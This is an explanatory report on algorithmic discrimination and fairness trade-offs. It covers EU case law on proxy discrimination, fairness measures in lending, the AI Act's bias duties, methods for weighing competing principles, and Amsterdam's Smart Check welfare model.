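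Their argument builds on cases in which the decision-maker never mentioned the protected characteristic. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination. In the British case *James v Eastleigh*, a council gave free swimming to everyone who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. A man of 61 had to pay, and the House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination, although the council only wanted to help pensioners.

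British courts look for an "exact correspondence", which means that everyone a rule disadvantages must have the protected characteristic, though the rule need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The swimming pool's rule met this test because it disadvantaged only men, even though men over 65 swam for free.

The Court of Justice has been less consistent. In *WABE* (2021), it said an employer's ban on large, conspicuous religious or political signs could be direct religious discrimination, even though the ban also applied to people wearing large political badges. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), it found no direct ethnic discrimination when a Danish lender demanded extra proof of identity from a customer born outside the EU, because country of birth does not establish ethnic origin.

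*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) turns these cases into two questions about a model. The first is whether a feature, or combination of features, is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. The paper suggests asking whether the person would have had the feature but for the characteristic. The second is whether the feature significantly influenced the worse outcome. For example, a photograph may reveal a person's skin colour, but the model may not use that information.

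A combination of features can be a perfect proxy even when no single feature is. Suppose a school admitted only boys until 1990. Neither having attended it nor being over 60 reveals much about an applicant's sex, but any applicant who fits both descriptions is a man.

Standard statistics can also miss a perfect proxy. Weerts and colleagues measured the association between sex and relationship to the householder in US census records of 48,842 people. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable), it was only 0.271, because other relationship categories reveal much less about sex than "husband" and "wife" do. Yet almost everyone recorded as "husband" was male and almost everyone recorded as "wife" was female, so a model that gave wives lower scores would almost certainly discriminate directly.

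Amazon's abandoned recruitment model shows where European law might separate direct from indirect discrimination. The model marked down CVs that mentioned women's colleges or women's chess teams. Almost everyone who attends a women's college is a woman, so a European court could treat that penalty as direct discrimination, and the model's accuracy would be irrelevant. A penalty for speaking quickly would be indirect discrimination at most, because men speak quickly too.

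The theory is harder to apply to a credit model that uses hundreds of weak proxies. Together, the proxies might identify an applicant's sex 95 per cent of the time, but the correspondence would not be exact, because some of the people the model penalised would be men. No court has settled how complicated a combination of proxies it would accept.

### The Danish housing judgment

In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, returned to the question of ethnic origin in a case about Danish public housing (C-417/23, summarised in *Prohibition of discrimination*, 2025). Danish law requires some deprived neighbourhoods to reduce their share of public family housing to 40 per cent by 2030. The requirement applies where, for five years, more than half the residents have been "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". Neighbourhoods with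 similar social problems but fewer such residents are exempt. In the town of Slagelse, a housing association decided to sell 136 homes and ended 17 tenants' leases.

The Court of Justice left the Danish court to decide whether this was direct discrimination but made several points that help the tenants. Ethnic origin depends on a combination of factors, such as nationality, religion, language and background. Neither nationality nor country of birth is enough alone, but either can count alongside other factors. A criterion can be based on ethnic origin even if it covers many ethnic groups, and even if some of the people it harms belong to none of them. A higher risk of losing one's home can itself be less favourable treatment. The judges added that the documents lawmakers produced while preparing the law may help show what the law was based on.

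Its Advocate General, who advises the judges, had gone further that February, concluding that the distinction between Western and non-Western immigrants is based on ethnic origin, according to The Brussels Times' *Forced integration of migrants in Denmark can be discrimination, European court rules* (2025).

The judgment supports part of Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth's argument. Suppose a lender's model lowers a person's score if many of their neighbours have a non-Western background. Under the British test, the lender could answer that some of those it refused were ethnic Danes, but that would not be enough under the Danish judgment. People whom a model only flags for extra checks might also have a claim, if the flag puts them at greater risk of a serious loss.

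The judgment is less useful for deciding whether using an ordinary postcode is direct discrimination. The court said that direct discrimination exists when a consideration relating to ethnic origin determined the decision. The Danish criterion was written into a statute, and there is a record of the debate behind it. There is no such record for a model that learns from repayment data that some postcodes are risky, so its use of them will probably still count as indirect discrimination, unless the developer chose to include postcodes because of who lives in them.

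### Why a developer cannot program the legal test

Even if everyone agreed that a case involved indirect discrimination, software could not calculate whether the disparity was legal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that European judges decide too much case by case for the assessment to be automated. A court has to choose which group was disadvantaged, whom to compare it with, how large the disadvantage must be and what evidence to accept. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and mostly approve of it, because it lets judges consider history and the severity of the harm.

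Developers cannot derive a numerical threshold for discrimination from two relevant Court of Justice rulings. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women in the British workforce met the conditions of a rule on compensation for dismissal, and the Court did not think the gap looked considerable. In *Kalliri*, it relied on the fact that "far more women than men" were too short to meet a height requirement, but did not say how large the difference had to be.

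The choice of comparison groups can also decide a case. If a court compares religious with non-religious employees, a ban on all religious clothing seems to leave many believers unaffected. If the court compares people whose faith requires such clothing with everyone else, the ban harms only the first group.

Wachter and colleagues found that in some judgments, European courts implicitly test whether a protected group makes up most of the people harmed. This works reasonably well for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 Black employees, and a rule harms 10 of each. The rule passes this test because Black people are only half of those harmed, even though it harms every Black employee and a tenth of the white ones.

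### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues suggest giving courts a standard set of figures instead, based on a measure called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a protected group's share of the people who were refused with its share of the people who were approved, among applicants who are alike in some relevant respect R. A disparity exists when:

share of the refused with R > share of the approved with R

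Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a bank, some for car loans and some for business loans. R is the type of loan.

| | Women among the approved | Women among the refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car loans | 240 of 800 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0 points |
| Business loans | 180 of 300 (60%) | 520 of 700 (74.3%) | 14.3 points |
| All loans together | 420 of 1,100 (38.2%) | 580 of 900 (64.4%) | 26.3 points |

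Overall, women make up a much larger share of refused applicants than of approved ones, partly because more of them applied for business loans, which the bank usually refuses. The differences for each type of loan can be combined into an average weighted by the number of applicants. Each type had 1,000 applicants, so they count equally, and the average is 7.1 points. The type of loan explains most of the original 26.3-point difference, but women who apply for business loans still do worse than men who do.

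Conditioning can reverse a gap. In the 1970s, women made up 32 per cent of the applicants admitted to six departments at the University of California, Berkeley, and 46 per cent of those rejected. When Wachter and colleagues compared applicants within each department and averaged the results, women made up 42 per cent of the admitted and 40 per cent of the rejected. More women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

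The measure suits lending because it needs no record of who would have repaid. But a badly chosen R can hide discrimination, for example if the bank's staff steer women away from car loans. The version of demographic parity that compares only similar people has the same problem. Adding more conditions makes the groups smaller, and some will then show a gap by chance. Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average.

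The measure can also understate harm to a small minority. Suppose a bank refuses all 10 minority applicants and approves half of the other 990. The minority makes up 0 per cent of the approved and 2 per cent of the refused, a difference of only 2 percentage points. Wachter and colleagues rightly criticised the majority test for failing small groups, and a court that looked only at this difference would partly repeat that failure, so it should also consider the approval rates.

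In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023), Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues tested the measure, together with a training method designed to equalise selection rates, on three standard datasets, including COMPAS. The method worked differently on each dataset, and they concluded that whether a result is legally fair depends on the case and its justification. This is consistent with the view of Wachter and colleagues, who present the measure as evidence for a judge rather than a verdict.

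### Preserving or changing existing inequality

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, a later article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, divides fairness measures into two types. As Kelly-Lyth explains, a perfect predictor would satisfy a "bias preserving" measure. Equalized odds and equal opportunity are examples, and both take the existing difference between the groups as given. A perfect predictor can violate a "bias transforming" measure, such as demographic parity.

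The main example is the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to assign grades in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It matched each school's grades to its past results, so excellent students at schools with poor records got lower marks than they deserved. The designers intended the algorithm to reproduce past results, and in doing so it also reproduced past inequalities in schooling.

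Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, which requires improving the real position of disadvantaged groups as well as applying the same rules to everyone. On this view, a firm that chooses a bias-preserving fairness measure may have to justify the disparity that remains, and a bias-transforming measure is usually the better choice.

The first conclusion is stronger than the second. An unequal outcome can require justification even when error rates are equal. But the law lets a firm keep a disparity it can justify, so it does not generally require bias-transforming measures. In *YS v NK*, a case about cuts to large pensions, the Advocate General suggested that a rule needs less justification if it only reflects an existing economic inequality and does not make it worse. Her opinion did not bind the court, but it is hard to reconcile with a general duty to correct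 past inequality. Lowering the threshold for one group might also be direct discrimination against the other, unless it fits within the narrow rules on positive action.

### Rulings on real systems

The few rulings on automated systems have depended more on simple facts about the design than on fairness measures. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal considered a credit score used by the finance company Svea Ekonomi, which had refused a man credit for an online purchase. The score was based on statistics about groups rather than his own finances. Men got fewer points than women, and native Finnish speakers got fewer than native Swedish speakers. Age and place of residence also affected the score. The tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds, an easy case because the protected characteristics were inputs to the score.

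In December 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo, a food delivery company, had indirectly discriminated against riders who took part in union action. Deliveroo used a ranking to decide which riders could book shifts first. Riders lost points if they missed a booked shift or cancelled it late for any reason, including a strike. Trade unions brought the case, and the court ordered Deliveroo to pay €50,000.

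According to *Counterfactual fairness: The case study of a food delivery platform's reputational-ranking algorithm*, Deliveroo already corrected the ranking for riders who had an accident at work or could not use the app because of a fault. This evidence was especially damaging because it led the court to conclude that ignoring other good reasons for absence was a choice and not a technical limitation. In other industries too, a firm that makes one exception will find it difficult to argue that another is impossible.

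Facebook's job advertising raised a different problem, because the advertisers had not asked for an audience of one sex. The campaign group Global Witness bought adverts for various jobs in several countries and let Facebook's algorithm choose who saw them. In the Netherlands, the algorithm showed an advert for a receptionist almost entirely to women and one for a mechanic almost entirely to men. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in February 2025 that Facebook's owner, Meta, had discriminated.

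In October 2025, France's Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, also decided that Meta's system treated users differently according to sex and that this was indirect discrimination. It was responding to a complaint by Global Witness and two French women's organisations, whose tests had found the same pattern in France. The authority recommended that Meta change the system and report back within three months. Meta disagreed with the decision, which is not binding. The case still shows that outsiders can gather evidence about a secret algorithm if they can pay to use it.

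A claimant who establishes a presumption of discrimination can still lose. A Dutch student with dark skin complained that her university's exam software often failed to detect her face. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held that her experience, together with research on face recognition, was enough to shift the burden of proof to the university. A year later, it decided that the university had rebutted the presumption, although it criticised how the university had handled her complaint.

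### People the law does not reach

The directives protect different people in different settings. At work, they cover racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services, including loans, they cover only racial or ethnic origin and sex. If a bank's model gives lower scores to disabled applicants, those applicants must therefore rely on national law, which is broader in some countries, including Finland and the United Kingdom.

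The list of protected characteristics omits income and social class, although an automated score may depend heavily on both. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer list that includes social origin and property, but it binds member states only when they apply EU law. Software can also disadvantage groups that legislators did not anticipate, such as people with a particular browsing history.

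Discrimination on combined grounds is also difficult to challenge. In *Parris* (2016), the Court of Justice refused to recognise discrimination on the combined grounds of age and sexual orientation where neither ground alone established discrimination. A Black woman might therefore have no claim against a model that works badly for Black women but well for Black men and white women. However, Weerts and colleagues think the court has sometimes considered combined disadvantages without saying so.

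Proof is often the largest obstacle. Applicants may notice a rude interviewer, but they rarely know that a model has scored them, and they never see other people's scores. The Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, but that a refusal to disclose anything can count as evidence of discrimination. The right to an explanation recognised in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* helps a little more, but it covers only the applicant's own score.

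Some courts have counted secrecy against the organisation that relies on it. A Dutch welfare office used a risk model to choose addresses for home visits. The country's highest court for social security cases ruled the visits unlawful because it could not tell how the model worked and so could not rule out a claimant's suspicion of discrimination. This approach would help claimants considerably if other courts applied it to private companies.

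### What the AI Act adds

Anti-discrimination law usually operates after someone complains. The EU's AI Act instead requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias before selling them. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, access to public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance.

Providers must examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must guard against feedback loops, as when a lender's system learns only from applicants the lender approved. Providers must also keep technical records and tell customers what is known about how well the system works for particular groups.

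Customers have duties too. They must assign trained people to oversee the system, and they must tell applicants that they are using it to help make a decision about them. Public bodies, and banks that score individuals' credit, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

The Act does not define how much disparity is too much, and complying with it is no defence to a discrimination claim. A provider could use representative data, check it carefully, and still sell a model with an unjustified disparity. The Act also gives no compensation to a person who was wrongly refused. It may help claimants mainly by requiring companies to keep records, which equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can demand.

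These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The reform that introduced Article 4a, which covers using sensitive data to detect bias, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, largely because the technical standards were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that buys a credit model in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the Act's bias checks, though an applicant could sue under the equality laws from the first day.

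## How should conflicts between principles be settled?

Equality law rules out some of a bank's options and leaves it to choose among the rest. Whittlestone and colleagues explain why lists of ethical principles give little help with such choices. One principle they discuss comes from a UK House of Lords committee, which held that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it can generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Some algorithms diagnose illness more accurately than doctors, but their makers may be unable to explain the results that fully. A hospital that followed the principle would then have to give up a tool that could save lives, and the principle does not address that trade-off.

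Medicine has dealt with conflicts between principles for decades. Its best-known principles, from a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Beauchamp and Childress regard these only as guidelines, and a doctor still has to work out what each one means for a particular patient and how to balance them when they conflict. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) points out that medicine has shared goals, a long professional history and clear duties that doctors must answer for. AI developers have much less of this, so similar principles may guide them less well.

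Whittlestone and colleagues distinguish unavoidable conflicts from those that exist only because of current technology or institutions. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) catalogues ten interactions between principles, not all of which are conflicts. For example, transparency can help fairness, because publishing how a system works may reveal that it is unfair. The paper also states that fairness measures never improve accuracy. This is too strong, since better data on a badly predicted group can improve both.

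### Specifying and balancing

One method, called specification, is to make a vague principle more specific until the conflict disappears. A bank could specify privacy as "staff who decide on loans must not see applicants' ethnicity", which lets a separate team use the data to test for bias. Most people would probably accept that. Fairness is harder to specify. If it means "apply one threshold to everyone", it no longer conflicts with accuracy, but a critic could just as easily specify it as "approve equal shares of each group". Specification works best where people already agree on the details, and Beauchamp and Childress accept that it cannot remove every conflict.

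Balancing means deciding which principle should prevail in a particular case. Sanderson and colleagues summarise six conditions from Beauchamp and Childress for overriding a principle. Suppose the lender with groups A and B wants to override accuracy for the sake of equal approval rates:

1. It must have stronger reasons for equal rates than for accuracy.
2. The change must have a realistic chance of achieving its purpose. If the purpose is to help group B, that depends on how many new borrowers default.
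3. No morally better alternative may exist. The lender fails this condition if it has not yet tried its second model, which narrows the gap without losing accuracy.
4. It must sacrifice as little accuracy as the purpose requires.
5. It must limit the damage, perhaps by offering riskier borrowers smaller loans.
6. It must treat everyone affected impartially.

These conditions resemble the proportionality test in European discrimination law. They work well for exposing careless trade-offs, but the first leaves the hardest judgement to the developer. A developer who favours the greatest total benefit and one who favours the greatest benefit to the worst-off could reach opposite conclusions, each believing that all six conditions were met.

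Companies also use simpler methods. The crudest, according to Sanderson and colleagues, is to pick whichever principle is cheapest to follow or most pressing and ignore the others. Another is to draw a diagram of the design options and their effects. In one example, a bank wants software that recognises customers by voice. A neural network would increase accuracy by 5 per cent but be harder to explain, and adding photographs of customers' faces would increase it by 10 per cent but reduce privacy. Before building anything, the bank can see from the diagram what it would give up, but not whether the sacrifice is worthwhile. A third method gives each design a score for every principle and takes a weighted average. The result is less precise than it looks, because somebody has to decide how egalitarian a model is on a numerical scale.

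### Ranking principles and setting limits

Under a strict ranking, which John Rawls called lexical priority, a lower principle counts only when the options are equal on every higher one. *Formal Raising* (2026) builds this into software and gives the example of an attacker who asks where somebody is. The software ranks protecting life above telling the truth, so it rates lying as the better action. It still records the lie as a violation of truthfulness, so a reviewer can see which principle the decision violated. If two actions violate the same principles to the same degree, the software reports that its principles do not decide the case.

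A ranking is predictable and easy to audit, but it can give absurd results when the principles are matters of degree. Suppose a lender ranks accuracy above equality. It must then prefer a model with 80.1 per cent accuracy and a 20-point gap in approval rates to one with 80.0 per cent accuracy and no gap. Ignoring small differences in accuracy does not fully solve this. Suppose the lender treats models within half a point of each other as equally accurate:

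| Model | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80.0% | 5 points |
| Q | 80.4% | 10 points |
| R | 80.8% | 15 points |

P beats Q because it is fairer and about as accurate, and Q beats R for the same reason. But R beats P because it is clearly more accurate, so the lender has no best model.

Mixed schemes combine balancing with ranking, and rank principles only where that makes most sense. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) describes one from medical ethics that first balances principles of the same kind, such as doing good and avoiding harm, then gives priority to principles that do not depend on consequences.

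A constraint, by contrast, rules out certain options however great their benefits and leaves the choice among the others open. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes "hard ethics", which is non-negotiable and includes safety requirements, from "soft ethics", which allows trade-offs. It classifies fairness and privacy as soft ethics. A bank could not treat them entirely that way, because the law makes parts of both non-negotiable.

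Constraints protect people whom decision-makers might sacrifice when weighing harms against benefits, but constraints can also conflict with one another. Anti-classification forbids separate thresholds for different groups, while anti-subordination can support them, so the lender cannot treat both principles as absolute.

### Weighing consequences

Welfare economics compares policies by what they do to people's lives. Each person gets a number, called a utility, for how well off they would be under a policy. A social welfare function combines these numbers into one total. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, use a well-known family of such functions, where uᵢ is the utility of person i:

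W = Σ uᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or Σ log uᵢ when α = 1.

The number α sets how much priority the worse-off receive. At α = 0, the function adds up everyone's utility. As α grows, it comes closer to counting only the worst-off person's utility. Suppose one loan would raise an applicant's utility from 1 to 2, and another loan would raise a second applicant's from 2 to 3. At α = 0 the two loans are equally valuable. At α = 1 the worse-off applicant's loan counts 1.7 times as much, and at α = 2 it counts three times as much.

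Chen and colleagues asked when this function would recommend equal approval rates. In their examples, a modest concern for the worse-off was often enough, and with α = 1 the function frequently recommended a higher approval rate for the disadvantaged group than for everyone else. The result changed in a scenario where some borrowers would default on a mortgage and lose their homes, and a third of the disadvantaged group could expect to be worse off with a loan than without one. If the lender approved 80 per cent of all applicants, no value of α supported equal rates, because the function never recommends a loan that is expected to harm the borrower. The ranges of benefit are invented, so the examples show how the method works, not what a real bank should do.

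The main difficulty is finding the utilities. A lender knows what it loses from a default but rarely what the borrower loses, and the choice of α is a moral judgement. A lender that skips the calculation still acts as if it had made such a judgement. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, proved that any set of decisions by a classifier is one that a welfare-maximising planner would choose under some set of weights on people's interests.

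### Mapping the best available options

A lender can see which trade-offs are possible before deciding how much weight to give profit and fairness. It plots many policies by both measures, then discards any policy that another beats on one and at least matches on the other. The remaining policies form the Pareto frontier.

For the lender with groups A and B, the frontier runs from the single threshold to equal approval rates. Moving 100 loans from A to B closes the 20-point gap but reduces the lender's net value by 40 units. If applicants' chances of repaying change steadily on both sides of the 50 per cent threshold, moving 50 loans halves the gap and reduces net value by only 10 units, because the first people exchanged have nearly equal chances of repaying. A lender that compared only the two extremes might miss this compromise.

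Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, recommend that lenders, borrowers and regulators look at the trade-off frontier together before anyone imposes a fairness rule. In their example with German credit data, the cost to the lender depended heavily on the definition of fairness. When they judged fairness by how well the worse-off group did, separate thresholds for each group kept about 98 per cent of the lender's maximum profit. When they required both groups to benefit equally on average, the lender kept less than 75 per cent.

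A policy on the frontier can still be objectionable. Wilms and Heitz (2026) proved in *Fairness vs Performance* that for a wide range of fairness measures, every policy on the frontier uses thresholds that can differ by group, which a right to equal treatment may forbid. Some of these policies prefer people with worse prospects. One of the paper's examples could describe a medical treatment that helps patients who have a disease and harms those who do not. To equalise the average benefit between groups with the least loss of performance, the best policy for one group treated patients who were less likely to have the disease and refused those most likely to have it. This is a form of levelling down that a graph of averages would not reveal.

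The frontier can also move after the lender acts on it. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) studied what happens when loans change borrowers' later ability to repay. If lending to people at the break-even point makes them better customers than refusing them would, a fairer policy can eventually be better for the lender too. But the lender's accuracy can also improve because borrowers have become worse off, since people almost certain to default are easy to refuse correctly. The lender should therefore track what happens to borrowers as well as its own results.

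Calculation cannot determine which point on the frontier to choose. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a bank and representatives of its customers first look at the two extremes, then discuss the options between them. It describes the final choice as "not guided by any kind of theory".

### Letting people decide

Whittlestone and colleagues conclude that unavoidable trade-offs need a political process with extensive public involvement. A bank could ask a panel of applicants to choose among the possible trade-offs, or a parliament could set the limits and leave a regulator to apply them. People affected by a decision may know about harms that are missing from the data, and an elected body has an authority that a bank's data scientists lack.

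However, voting does not guarantee a fair result. If the lender's 2,000 applicants voted purely out of self-interest, A would favour the single threshold and B equal rates, and the vote would be tied. A disadvantaged group is often a minority, so it would usually lose. Parliaments also move slowly and cannot review every model. They are better suited to general questions, such as whether lenders may ever use different thresholds, than to setting the threshold for car loans.

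### The lender's two policies

The methods disagree about the lender's choice between one threshold and equal approval rates. Suppose a repaid loan is worth 3 points to the borrower, a default costs the borrower 1 point, and each unit of the lender's net value is worth 1 point. Switching to equal rates takes 100 loans from A, of which 60 would be repaid, and gives 100 to B, of which 40 will be repaid. The effects are:

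- Group A loses 60 × 3 − 40 × 1 = 140 points.
- Group B gains 40 × 3 − 60 × 1 = 60 points.
- The lender loses 40 points.

If every point counts equally, the single threshold is better by 120 points. Equal rates are better only if a point for B counts more than three times as much as a point for anyone else. In Hu and Chen's terms, a lender that chooses equal rates acts as if it gave B's interests at least that weight.

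Now suppose a borrower who defaults loses much more, 3 points. Group B's 100 new loans then produce 120 points of benefit and 180 points of harm, a net loss of 60 points. Group A also loses 60 points, so equal rates make both groups and the lender worse off, and giving more weight to Group B can't change that. Hu and Chen proved that tightening a fairness constraint on a real type of classifier can have the same effect.

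Equal approval rates can also lead to lower credit scores than a single threshold would. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled lending where repaying raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it. If repaying adds 50 points and defaulting subtracts 100, the lender's single threshold raises the average score in B by 8 points, while equal approval rates raise it by only 4. The average gain in A goes up from 12 to 13 points, because some of the people who no longer get loans would have defaulted. Equal approval rates, though meant to help B, would therefore leave it further behind A than the single threshold would.

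Mistaken labels have the opposite effect. Suppose the lender's records count late payers in B as defaulters, and 70 of the 100 new borrowers would actually repay. With the original costs, B now gains 180 points from equal rates, A still loses 140, and the lender gains 20. Liu and colleagues similarly found that fairness constraints are less likely to harm a disadvantaged group when the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay.

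The table shows which of the two policies each method favours.

| Method | Original assumptions | Labels too harsh on B | Default costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking, equal rates first | Equal rates | Equal rates | Equal rates |
| Strict ranking, accuracy first | One threshold | Equal rates | One threshold |
| Welfare, all points equal | One threshold | Equal rates | One threshold |
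| Welfare, B's points count four times | Equal rates | Equal rates | One threshold |
| Right to the same threshold | One threshold | One threshold | One threshold |

The first and last rows never change, because those methods ignore what happens to borrowers. They therefore reliably protect against a lender that adjusts its estimates to suit itself, but they can also require a policy that hurts everyone. The right to the same threshold does less damage when the labels are wrong, because it lets the lender correct them. Many of the reliable borrowers in B would then pass the single threshold.

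### An order of questions

More of these answers change with the facts about labels and defaults than with the choice between the two welfare weightings, so it makes sense to settle the facts first and choose between values once fewer options remain. A lender, employer or public body could ask the following questions in order.

1. **Should software make or shape this decision at all?** Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, warn that people who start with a model never get the chance to ask. They advise great caution where the relevant facts are unmeasurable or people still disagree about what fairness requires. Criminal sentencing is an example, because a risk score measures only one of at least seven purposes of punishment and may lead judges to neglect the others. The case for scoring ordinary loans is stronger, since a bank can observe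 whether its borrowers repay.

2. **Does the label measure what matters?** The lender should check whether it has recorded late payers as defaulters before it debates approval rates.

3. **What does the law exclude or require?** In the United States, it probably excludes different thresholds by race, and it may require the lender to switch to its second model.

4. **Which errors harm whom, and how badly?** Selbst and colleagues note that a false positive in CV screening costs an employer only a little extra work, while one in criminal justice can keep a person in jail. The lender needs to know what refusals and defaults do to people in each group, which it could learn by following a sample of applicants for a few years.

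5. **Which conflicts would disappear with a better model or better data?** The lender can try its second model and ask applicants for rent records. If the remedy will take years to develop, it has to decide whether to wait, and Whittlestone and colleagues point out that waiting postpones the benefits too.

6. **Who decides what is left, for what reasons, and how can people appeal?** The lender should record the options it rejected, the weights it used and who approved them. Applicants need a way to challenge their own refusals, and somebody representing each group needs a way to challenge the policy. The lender should also set a date for reviewing it, because both the evidence and people's views of fairness will change.

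The answer to a later question can make it necessary to return to an earlier one. If the lender finds that default ruins many borrowers and that its model cannot predict which ones, it may have to reconsider whether to offer the loan in that form.

### Objections

Critics of balancing say it hides power. A lender that claims to have "balanced" fairness and accuracy may simply have preferred profit, and Whittlestone and colleagues warn that figures for costs and benefits often conceal value judgements. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) adds that the phrase "cost of fairness" implies that fairness must be justified but accuracy need not be. The lender can partly answer this criticism by publishing its weights and reporting the losses on both sides. The lender loses 40 units under equal rates, but under the original assumptions group B loses 60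 points under the single threshold. The lender still makes the decision, but outsiders can dispute a specific claim.

Public participation can be a token gesture. Selbst and colleagues observe that companies and researchers strongly influence which definition of fairness prevails, while the people subject to the technology often have little say. Researchers may also listen mainly to groups they already know. A bank could consult a few customers only after it had chosen its model. A public panel is more likely to influence the choice if it meets beforehand, sees the real options and gets a written answer when the bank rejects its advice. It should also include people the bank has refused, who are harder to find than its customers and have more reason to object.

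Selbst and colleagues' main criticism is that technical work on fairness treats the model as if it were the whole system. A developer might guarantee that a risk tool produces only a small racial gap at certain thresholds. If judges override it more often for one race, as they did in Kentucky, the gap in who goes to jail could be much larger. The same tool may also work differently in a neighbouring court with different local concerns. This is a serious objection to all the calculations above, which assume that the lender's staff follow the model's recommendations. But it is a reason to measure more of the system. Selbst and colleagues do not reject mathematics, and they suggest that developers include at least one social element, such as the staff who use a tool, in what they model and test.

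Finally, weighing welfare may sacrifice people's rights. A policy can produce the highest total welfare while treating a small group badly, if everyone else gains enough. Giving priority to the worse-off reduces this risk but creates another. In two of the three scenarios that Chen and colleagues studied, when α was high enough, loans went to every member of the disadvantaged group, or as many as supply allowed, before anyone in the other group. Reliable borrowers in the better-off group would lose loans because of their group membership.

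A common answer is to treat rights as limits and weigh welfare only among the policies that respect them. This seems the best way to combine the two, though it may rule out some policies that would improve welfare. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who generally favour a single threshold, accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. A society that forbids such standards gives up that possible benefit unless it achieves the same goal by other means, such as grants.

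## What happened when institutions tried to build fair systems?

Amsterdam has tried harder than most public bodies to make an automated system fair. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications that probably contained serious errors. Caseworkers already did this, passing suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It also hoped to keep people out of debt because, as Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains, residents must repay any benefits they were not entitled to.

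Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. The city gave them several versions of the model but could not legally share applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes these tests and their main weakness, which is that the journalists had to trust the city's figures. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

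### The measure Amsterdam chose

Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affects the score.

The label was less satisfactory, because the city's staff had decided which of the 3,400 past investigations used to train the model were "investigation-worthy", a judgement the city admitted was subjective. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on such data is likely to flag too many people.

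The city measured fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people in a group who were wrongly flagged divided by everyone in that group. It wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
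| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Dutch applicants fared worse on the last measure. These figures imply that staff considered about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of Dutch applicants worth investigating. Because these base rates differed so much, an imperfect model could not satisfy all four measures.

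The false positive share also guarantees less than it may seem to. If the city had cut the non-Dutch figure to 13.7 per cent, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in their application would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a similar Dutch applicant. This is because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants had faultless applications. The city's measure suits someone who cares about the total burden on a community, but the false positive rate is better for someone concerned with the risk to each blameless person.

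### A correction that did not last

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30 per cent more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women, according to the MIT Technology Review article, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

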